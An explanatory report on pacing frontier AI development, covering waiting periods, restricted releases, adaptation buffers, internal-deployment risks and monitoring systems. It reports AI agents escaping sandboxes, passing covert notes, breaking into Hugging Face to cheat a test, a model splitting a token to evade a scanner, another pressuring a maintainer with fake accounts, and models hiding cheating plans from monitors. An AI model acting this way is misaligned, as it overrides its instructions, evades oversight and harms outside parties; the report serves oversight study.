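Wang's fingerprint leaves little room for argument about dates. Further training changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint, so each new checkpoint needs its own wait. If a developer files a checkpoint every five days under a ten-day rule, the first clears on day 10 and the next on day 15, and from then on staff always work with a model that is between 10 and 15 days old. Training continues throughout, and the wait becomes a constant lag, as Wang intends. But under a 90-day rule, the same developer would have 18 checkpoints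 waiting at any time, far more than a testing team could study closely. The team would have to pick a few and argue that the rest were similar.

Wang considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint too, but decided against it because developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also keep improving their algorithms while they waited, then apply all the improvements at once when training resumed.

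The other judgement, whether a model is capable enough for the rule to apply, is harder to verify with a fingerprint. Under Wang's proposal, the rule would cover a whole model family as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. If each model were compared only with the one before it, a developer could make large capability gains in small steps without ever waiting. A developer that wrongly said its model was exempt would face a penalty, which Wang does not specify. In an emergency, the auditor could clear one named checkpoint early, for example to counter another model that was already causing harm.

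Even a well-drafted waiting-period rule does not cover the time before there is a checkpoint to file, or the testing itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A waiting period would probably not have prevented the incident either, because it began during testing, which every serious proposal allows during the wait.

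### Rivals that do not wait

A company that waits alone may fall behind its competitors. If Gould and Bostock's result for the whole path to superintelligence is a fair guide to one company's position, a 14-day wait would set the company back only about five weeks in total, and a 60-day wait roughly four months. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He therefore offers the 14-day wait voluntarily and asks for a law that would impose the 60-day wait on his competitors too.

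Häggström rejects this reasoning. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. The disagreement depends on what would happen if the company fell behind. Waiting alone would gain some time and do little harm if its rivals are as careful as it is, but it could put a worse-protected model in the lead if they are less careful. Anthropic clearly believes its rivals are less careful, and it has a commercial interest in believing so.

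A national law would leave foreign developers free to continue. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by about four to eight months, so the four-month delay from a 60-day rule could use up between half and all of that lead. The group expects the real loss to be smaller, since much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. It estimates that China would still need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely.

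### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

The November essay disclosed three delays besides the 14-day trial, and several news reports conflated them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to a model's public release and its use by staff. The headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also referred to a release, but the article said that Anthropic had pushed back training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) called it a training delay.

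*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". Johnson quotes a separate passage in which Amodei describes the other two delays without giving a number of weeks for either.

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment |
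| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | The filters were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | No period stated | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |

Amodei said that no incident, or credible worry about one, had prompted the pretraining delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The January date is therefore a conditional minimum, while the release delay has a condition but no date. The 14-day trial is the only pure waiting period in the essay. The pretraining delay is more like a capability margin, since there is no finished model to study and the company is using the time to build protections first.

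Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. The essay's other measures make a sham less likely. Nolan reports that dozens of technical staff have already moved to alignment, security and related work, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are following. Those moves take people away from other work whatever the training schedule was. Anthropic also has outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company. They could check whether a training run had really been due in November if Anthropic gave them the records and let them publish the answer.

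### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI delayed a release to give other people time to prepare as early as 2019, when it published GPT-2 in stages. It released the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. This gave the company time to look for misuse of each version before publishing the next. In August, about six months after the first release, two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, ended OpenAI's control over the timing by releasing their own copy of the full-size model.

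Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, according to a post by Amodei reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it publicly, saying the model was too good at finding flaws in software. During the delay, it gave a small group of partners working on cyber defence access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first.

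On 9 June, about two months after partners got access to a model of the same class, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. This time Anthropic restricted what people could use the model for rather than who could use it. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards against hacking, which passed some requests to a weaker model, so the public did not get everything the partners had. The government order that interrupted access three days after the release covered all foreign nationals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

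Whether this treatment of Mythos was justified depends on how good it was at hacking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Epoch found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

The review only partly supports Glasswing. It supports keeping the model away from the public, because exploiting a flaw is what directly hurts people. But defenders mostly need to find flaws, and the benefit there was uncertain. Exploits help defenders to some extent, since a working attack proves that a flaw is serious and helps a team decide what to repair first. A fair measure of the programme would be how many dangerous flaws the partners fixed, and how many of their customers installed the fixes, before attackers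 could use a similar model.

Scientific American reported in June that sceptics saw Anthropic's warnings as business strategy. The company had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity. Amodei says Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay. The warnings could have been business strategy even if the delay did shorten that lead. Epoch AI's finding means that the restriction had a basis in what the model could do, though it doesn't reveal anyone's motives.

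### When only the developer has the new model

Anthropic's own staff could use Mythos from 24 February, more than three months before any comparable model went on general sale. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this gap is dangerous. The essay, written in June, says it would have been best to release Mythos soon after training, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe and the public would have learned what AI could do. If companies release rarely and then all at once, people face a bigger jump with less preparation. It also says that an arrangement like Glasswing provides only some of the benefits of a full release.

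The essay is tentative, and its author concedes that delaying a release probably reduces misuse in the short term. The author mainly recommends that a developer not delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use. Mowshowitz's worry about an early release of Mythos concerns the first few weeks, when the essay's case against delay is weakest. A two-month wait to give defenders time is easier to justify than a year-long one, during which the public would lose track of what the companies were using.

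Under Patel's rule, a company could take as long as it liked to build safeguards for the public version of a model, but it could not use the model to build a successor in the meantime. Brinton similarly suggests in *If it's not safe for the public* that companies should use only publicly released models in their own research. Patel thinks the gap between internal and public models will otherwise grow, because preparing a public version takes a lot of work that doesn't advance the company's research, and the leading company will increasingly prefer to continue its research.

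Patel argues that if a developer cannot trust a model with the public, it should not trust it to build the next model, which he considers the riskier job. This is persuasive when the worry is that the model itself will misbehave, but less so when the worry is misuse. An obedient model could be dangerous in the hands of a criminal and safe with a vetted researcher, so a developer could have good reasons to keep it in-house. Patel replies that a monitor too weak to catch a user making a bioweapon would also miss a group of rogue agents. But those are different things to detect, and a company might be good at only one of them. His rule would also give a company in a hurry to start its next model a strong reason to release the current one before the filters were ready.

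### How long the adaptation buffer lasts

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, introduced the term "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer is the time between when a leading developer first reaches a dangerous ability and when almost anyone can have it. Toner doubts that governments can stop AI abilities from spreading, because they get cheaper so quickly, and would rather use the buffer to make society harder to hurt. A restricted release can help defenders use this time but has little effect on when it ends, which depends mostly on when somebody else builds or publishes an equivalent model.

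For hacking, there are several ways to estimate the length. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put open models in general about four to eight months behind closed ones, and the institute's later comparison on hacking put them about four months behind. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had a Mythos-class model and six months after the partners got access. Epoch AI's figure of seven months ahead of trend is similar, though it compares Mythos with expected progress at the frontier, and followers might take longer.

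A reasonable estimate for hacking is therefore four to eight months of protection, starting on the day a leading developer has the ability. The Mythos case may slightly overstate the protection, since Anthropic reported the match in October and GLM-5.3 could have reached that level earlier. It may also understate it, because a near match on one skill by one developer doesn't give everyone the ability.

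Defenders can use only part of the buffer. With Mythos, two of the eight months had passed before the Glasswing partners could start. In the remaining six, they had to find the flaws, write the fixes, and persuade customers to install them. A company can give defenders more time by granting them access sooner, but this leaves less time to test the model first.

Falling costs extend the estimate in some cases. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI calculated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The time for a cost to fall from *C*₀ to *C*₁ is then

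*t* = ln(*C*₀ / *C*₁) / ln 13 years

At the average rate, a tenfold fall in cost takes nearly 11 months. If an attack needed $5,000 of computing when an open-weight model could first carry it out, a criminal with $500 would have to wait almost another year. The rate varies widely, though. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75 per cent fell about 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. At that speed, a tenfold fall takes about six months.

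Cost doesn't protect anyone if an ability is cheap to use from the start. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest break-in to the AI Security Institute's hardest network needed about $50 of computing, which an ordinary thief can afford. The buffer for such an ability ends when someone publishes the weights of an equivalent model.

Developers have some influence over that date. The AI Futures Project attributes much of China's progress to distillation from American models, and imitators get fewer answers to copy from a model that only a few dozen partners can query. A restricted release may therefore lengthen the buffer as well as help defenders use it. Theft of the weights would shorten the buffer, because the thief would immediately have the original model without the filters. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to protect their weights from a foreign government.

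Four to eight months helps more against some dangers than others. A software company can fix a flaw in days and send the fix to millions of machines, so the time is valuable even if some hospitals and factories are slow to install it. Defences against a new pathogen, such as vaccines, stockpiles and better ventilation, can take years, and giving selected partners early access to the model would not get those defences ready in time. For biological risks, a developer therefore has to rely more on filters and on protecting the weights. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that refusing dangerous biology requests harms defenders less than refusing hacking requests.

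## Risks that arise before public release

Filters and access rules limit what customers can do with a model, but a model can cause harm before it is released. In January 2025, METR argued that the leading companies' safety policies, and much outside testing including its own, put too much weight on public release. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who use them, whereas a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still on its developer's computers. METR thought a better comparison was research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories must take strict precautions long before there is a product.

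METR described three dangers that a model can pose before its public release: someone could steal its weights, the company's own staff could secretly misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. METR also mentioned models that could automate AI research, which could make a company's technology much more powerful without the public knowing.

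| Danger | When it can begin | What a test at public release can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | As soon as training produces something worth stealing | Very little, because the weights exist whether or not the company releases the model |
| Misuse by the company's staff | When staff get access | Nothing, if they already have the model |
| A model acting outside its instructions | During training, testing or internal use | Nothing about harm already done, though it may keep the model from customers |
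| Faster AI research inside the company | When researchers start using the model | Nothing, because a model can speed up research without ever going on sale |

METR wants companies, at a minimum, to test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely. A company could use the results to decide how well to guard the model's weights and what to let staff do, but testing would not stop a thief or a dishonest employee. Full protection against insiders would be very demanding. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that once models can automate research, every developer should have a strong argument that even malicious employees, including the chief executive, could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this industry-wide recommendation alone.

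There is some evidence that internal use turns up problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. While a limited number of staff were using it, the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and restored limited access. This supports METR's view that internal use carries its own risks, but it also shows that a small internal trial can work as a test. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the same day it linked its own models to a much more serious failure.

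### The break-in at Hugging Face

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's platform, where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report.

The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 problems in which a model has to exploit a flaw in software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI was using it to measure how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally block such work. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. Many copies of the models, known as agents, worked on separate problems in isolated computers that were not supposed to reach the internet. But those computers could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service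 could reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used them to reach the internet.

The agents were trying to cheat on the problems, some of which may have had no solution. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. The agents left each other messages on the package service, and 93 per cent of the problems they discussed were among those 198. They searched online for answers and concluded that Hugging Face might have them. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the production systems that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level control over part of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. They later took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

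Much of this could not have improved the agents' scores, because most of them already had the right answer and OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they got it. These agents had read a public description of the test and believed the grader would also check their method.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left each other notes during training, then reached the internet | An internal team saw both in late May |
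| 26 and 27 June | Gained administrator control of the package service during a hacking test | Staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Closed the known routes, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8 to 13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 16 to 21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert on 19 July, traced the attack the next day and disclosed it on 21 July |

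Hugging Face had publicly reported a break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed anything wrong.

A check required only before public release would not have covered the research model, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. The incident is therefore the clearest support so far for METR's argument. It also shows that noticing a problem is not enough. Some staff had seen the agents' messages weeks before the July outage, but the colleagues who handled the outage did not know about the messages or understand their significance. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on this point.

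*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times, reported that two employees had also warned top executives about security in general months earlier. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that models could come out on time. If that is right, the wish to release models on time made the tests themselves less safe.

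### Mythos 5 and a real software project

The AI Security Institute's incident with Claude Mythos 5 also began in a hacking test in July. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

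On 23 October, the AI Security Institute described replays of the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may not carry over to real work. Anthropic called the model's conduct in the original incident "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

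OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to reach outsiders, while Mythos 5 already had internet access. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and the tester was a government body with no product to launch. This kind of accident can therefore happen without commercial pressure or an unproven research model.

### Why the tests are hazardous

Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what it can do, but the model may be more dangerous during the test than it will ever be when customers use it. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

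Testers can keep some protections, though. A monitor that alerts staff when a model leaves the test does not lower the model's score, and neither does a secure barrier, unless the task needs the internet. OpenAI monitored many of its training runs but not these tests. It calculates that the monitoring it had in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That calculation may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked, because by late August the company knew what to look for.

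The hazard is likely to grow as tests get harder. Once models solve nearly all of the easier tests, developers need problems that their best models fail, and those are the problems on which a persistent model is most likely to look for another way to pass. In ExploitGym, the agents' messages were mostly about unsolved problems, which made up only 22 per cent of the set. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping or asking for help. This should help with ordinary work as well, but a hacking test still has to reward persistence to some extent, because a real attacker would persist.

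### Pausing training and rebuilding the barriers

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working in research systems where they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item. OpenAI used the separate two-week pause in reinforcement learning to strengthen its research systems, attack them as an intruder would and extend its monitoring.

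The Fortune article *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development over safety. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued. Experts told Fortune that investigating the incident had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack involving Hugging Face specifically. Its findings about Astra, which had no part in the attack, were another reason for them.

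OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. On 26 August, the company was still using smaller runs to check how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. By 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how frontier training would resume, or was resuming, with stronger defences, but this does not establish that the largest run had restarted. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November does not establish it either, because the model could have come from a different run.

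OpenAI's main change to the barriers was to put training and testing in an offline environment, so that fewer systems connect a model to the outside world. It then had its strongest models attack these barriers. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI finding such weaknesses itself is much better than Hugging Face finding them, but the results also suggest that nobody should assume isolation is complete.

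日本時事新聞 reports that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to them, so a fast stop would have made little difference without faster detection.

### Safety cases for training

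OpenAI's September guidelines require documentation before a frontier training run continues, but it does not yet have to be a full safety case, which is the long-term aim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as support for a decision to deploy. OpenAI is applying the idea earlier, to a model that training is still changing. Good behaviour so far is weak evidence of how such a model will behave later, so the argument has to rely more on barriers and monitoring than it would for a finished product. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI are not yet as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

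According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese news account of the guidelines, the documentation must cover how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on it. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

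The automatic stop would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because staff responded to the alert on 27 June, found the cause and decided that the test could continue. A rule that OpenAI announced in August fits that case better. Under that rule, responders should pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, and the June alert was real. Under the September guidelines, the discovery that agents were using the package service to communicate should also have undermined the argument that they were isolated, if somebody had recognised its importance.

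In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) objects to relying on safety cases at all. He mainly criticises a scheme in which outside auditors must accept a company's argument that a model is safe before the company deploys it. He thinks nobody knows how to make that argument convincingly for a model capable of serious harm. Reviewers would therefore rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and the company might carry on as before with their approval. He adds that a rule about dangerous deployments does nothing about the theft of a company's methods. He also compares waiting until danger is close to braking just before a cliff.

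OpenAI's version answers part of this, because it applies during training and covers the security of the research systems. The objection about judgement still applies, because OpenAI has published no standard that reviewers could use to know in advance when an argument is good enough, and the people with vetoes work for the company. They may use their vetoes well, as whoever held back GPT-6.1 Astra apparently did, but a veto is strong evidence of caution only once someone has used it against a run that the company badly wanted.

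### Reporting afterwards or approving first

Anthropic expects that, for now, the risk of sabotage by a model is greatest inside AI companies, where a model could influence the training of its successor and the evidence about its own safety. Its policy therefore covers models used internally. Anthropic must report on such a model within 30 days of finding that it poses significantly greater risk.

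This rule gives outsiders information but does not stop anyone from using the model. Suppose a company starts using a model internally on 1 March and makes such a finding on 20 March. The report is due by 19 April, seven weeks after internal use began. If the company never makes the finding, the 30 days never begin. A rule requiring prior approval would keep staff from using the model until someone had examined it, and the company would bear the burden of any delay.

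A 30-day reporting deadline can work when a problem builds up slowly and someone recognises it. In the Hugging Face incident, an internal OpenAI team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet by about 26 May. If OpenAI had treated that as a finding of greater risk, a report would have been due around 25 June, nearly two weeks before the agents regained internet access on 8 July. A 30-day deadline starting on 8 July would have changed nothing about the attack itself, because OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident only 13 days later.

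OpenAI now requires approval before internal deployment, but that would have come too late in this incident, because the agents escaped during training and testing. Approval also does little to help the public if the company approves its own work and publishes nothing. Anthropic publishes its risk reports, with some redactions, so outsiders can at least challenge the reasoning. A company could require approval before starting risky work, including training runs and tests, and publish its reasons soon afterwards.

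Existing procedures for internal models are narrower. OpenAI's framework for complying with Californian and European law covers internal use only in some cases, and then only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. This scope would leave out theft of the model's weights and misuse by staff.

### What early checks cost

Safety researchers have to run the most capable models to study how those models misbehave, so checks that slow all work on a model also slow safety research. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, which implies that some of it had stopped along with the other work. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work uses. On a fixed computing budget, this reduces the amount of work that can be done by about 17 per cent, including work on safety.

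Exempting safety research would reduce this drawback, but the exemption would also cover work like the hacking tests that went wrong in July, which were safety research. It would make more sense to base exemptions on what the model can access than on the purpose of the research. Reading a finished transcript is much less risky than giving a hacking task to a model with no safeguards, even if both are part of the same study.

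Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the leading models. Westover, who favours slowing down, concedes that safety cases might stop American companies for too long and let an adversary get ahead. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan OpenAI has since proposed to solve this problem with common rules. All leading developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each agreed level of ability. The plan leaves open where the first level should be and what a company must do to pass it.

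Someone would have to check compliance with common rules, which is harder before release than after. Anyone with an account can test a released model and dispute the developer's claims, but outsiders see only what the company shows them of an internal model. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) recognises that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but the institute wants to help the industry set standards and is not seeking to impose requirements.

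METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups, published 91 pages on how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI is therefore the public's main source on the first escape in May and the alert that failed to stop the test in June.

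Outsiders also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly, which would weaken outside scrutiny. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. The three acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating, and their letter is not enough to establish why OpenAI dismissed them. METR had asked in 2025 for much stronger protection for whistleblowers. Reviewers also must be able to choose which weeks they examine, and in this case they would have had good reason to ask for late May and June.

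## Monitoring a model in use, and withdrawing it

A developer that runs a model as a hosted service can record what the model does, look for problems and cut off access. OpenAI has published the most detail about how such a system works. Much of this describes how the company monitors its own research and staff, but OpenAI says it monitors public use of Astra in a similar way.

### From a recorded session to a shutdown

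Monitoring starts with a record of what the model did. For a simple chatbot, the request and the reply may be enough. An agent that works for hours also runs commands, opens files and calls other software, so OpenAI monitors Astra's full "trajectories" (the whole sequence of actions in a session) inside the company. The record includes the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out while working towards an answer.

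Monitoring the whole sequence of a model's actions matters because a model can break a rule through steps that each look harmless. In July 2026, OpenAI described a long-running model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been set. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only when the program ran. Neither piece would have triggered a scanner, but a reviewer with the full record could read the model's reasoning, where it had written that it was splitting the token to get round the scanner.

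No company has enough staff to read every session, so automated detectors screen them, starting with those that use the least computing power. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers: activation probes, an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, and a fuller automated investigation. The probes are small detectors that read the numbers inside the model as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to the later layers, which use more computing power and look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

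Human review is the last step in monitoring. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to rule out a real problem, and should pause the work if they can't. Even when everyone keeps to the schedule, an hour can pass between detection and the decision to pause.

Stopping the work is quick by comparison. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision. 凤凰网 reports that the monitoring system sends the central system the job's identification number. The next time that job asks the model for output, the software running the model checks the job's permission and refuses. OpenAI wants to remove the delay, which comes from temporarily stored permissions. If the central system breaks down or somebody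 tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is working again, including requests from any agent that disabled it.

The 35 seconds apply to research. Public services have separate arrangements for taking a model down, and developers usually respond there with something much smaller than a withdrawal. When the monitor halts a task by Astra, OpenAI may ask a ChatGPT or Codex user to review the action before the model continues. If a customer's software calls the model directly, the task ends. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a broader range of hacking requests from accounts it considers risky. A developer can go further by closing an account, switching off a feature for everyone or withdrawing the model.

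OpenAI set stricter requirements for the large reinforcement learning run it had paused over the summer, and restarted the run on 28 August.

### What it costs to watch everything

Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a day, and ten of them are seriously harmful. Its monitoring has three automated stages, each of which passes on 95 per cent of the harmful sessions it sees and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

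| Invented case | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions in a day | 10 | about 10 million |
| Passed on by the probes | 9.5 | 100,000 |
| Passed on by the reviewing model | 9.0 | 1,000 |
| Passed on by the investigating agent | 8.6 | 10 |

Staff receive about 19 alerts a day, and almost half are for sessions that are actually harmful. With the probes alone, they would have received 100,000 and soon stopped reading them. The extra stages miss about one harmful session a day that the probes had caught. The figures in the table also depend on the stages making unrelated mistakes. If all three wrongly flag the same harmless sessions, such as a security worker's legitimate tests, staff will get many more false alarms.

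Running the probe first also saves computing power. If a review by a second model takes half as much computing as the session itself, reviewing every session adds 50 per cent to the computing used. If the probe adds 0.1 per cent and passes one session in a hundred to the second model, the probe and the reviews together add about 0.6 per cent.

OpenAI's actual overhead is much higher, at roughly 20 per cent of the computation it monitors, though it varies a lot between types of work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, overstates this by calling it "a fifth of the machine", because the 20 per cent applies only to the monitored work. If that work were half of everything a company ran, the overhead would be 10 per cent of the total.

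Anthropic has published lower figures for a narrower task. In early 2025 its *Constitutional Classifiers* paper described filters that screen for attempts to get help with weapons and require 23.7 per cent more computing. By January 2026 the company had a version that also checks every exchange with a detector that uses little computing, and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. Anthropic estimated that this version needed about 1 per cent more computing, and the filters refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. On a service with 10 million sessions a day, that would still be about 5,000 refusals, presumably mostly of harmless requests.

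Google DeepMind reached a similar design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Pairing probes with a reviewing model gave the best accuracy for the money, and Google has put such probes into public versions of Gemini. The paper also reports that probes which work on short conversations can fail on long ones. This is a serious weakness because OpenAI had its trouble with agents' long sessions. Session length may also help explain the difference in cost, because a filter that checks a conversation for weapons advice has much less to do than a system that reconstructs hours of an agent's work.

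Monitoring can have gaps for reasons other than money, such as when it runs and which activity it covers. IT Brief Australia reported that an earlier OpenAI monitor covered tens of millions of sessions by the company's internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 sessions, or at most one in 10,000, triggered moderate alerts, many of them because of deliberate internal activity, and none triggered the highest level. This low rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the monitor reviewed sessions only after they had finished and did not cover the hacking tests in which agents later broke into Hugging Face.

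Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated what it could do. Monitoring is supposed to protect people when a developer has misjudged a model, but if the developer monitors only models it already considers dangerous, a model it wrongly considers safe goes unmonitored. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better, but it still depends on someone judging how capable a new model is.

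The burden also falls unevenly on competitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI had paused training but Anthropic saw no need to do so.

### What use reveals

The argument for learning from use is that testers can only write tests for failures they have thought of. Customers give a model odd instructions, leave it running for days and connect it to systems that no tester has seen. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions will turn up many times over millions of sessions, but a test of 1,000 sessions would probably miss it.

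OpenAI staff asked the company's long-running model to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The contest's instructions asked entrants to submit their work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the isolated environment that was supposed to keep it off outside sites, then posted its entry. Earlier models had given up when the environment blocked them, so a test based on their behavior would not have revealed the problem.

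After suspending access, OpenAI found that its models failed to retain instructions during long sessions, and training them to retain instructions improved their behaviour. Its new safeguards, which included a monitor that could pause a session, caught considerably more of the bad behaviour when the company replayed some of the situations. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

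That judgement is a little generous. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, but it might not have, and the monitor still failed by missing it.

The commentator Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, welcomed OpenAI's decision to take the model down but thought it bad news that this counted as good news. He warned that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". Each patch removes a failure that somebody noticed. If those failures share a cause, the cause remains, and later failures will increasingly be ones that monitoring cannot detect.

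Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI's researchers penalised a model in training whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in its chain of thought. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans to do so. A developer should therefore be careful about training directly against its monitor. It can also keep some real incidents out of training and use them later to check whether a fix works on failures the model was not trained on.

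Learning from a model's use works best when its failures are visible, do limited harm, and differ enough that each one teaches the developer something. In 2025, a developer withdrew a model over a failure that met the first two conditions unusually well.

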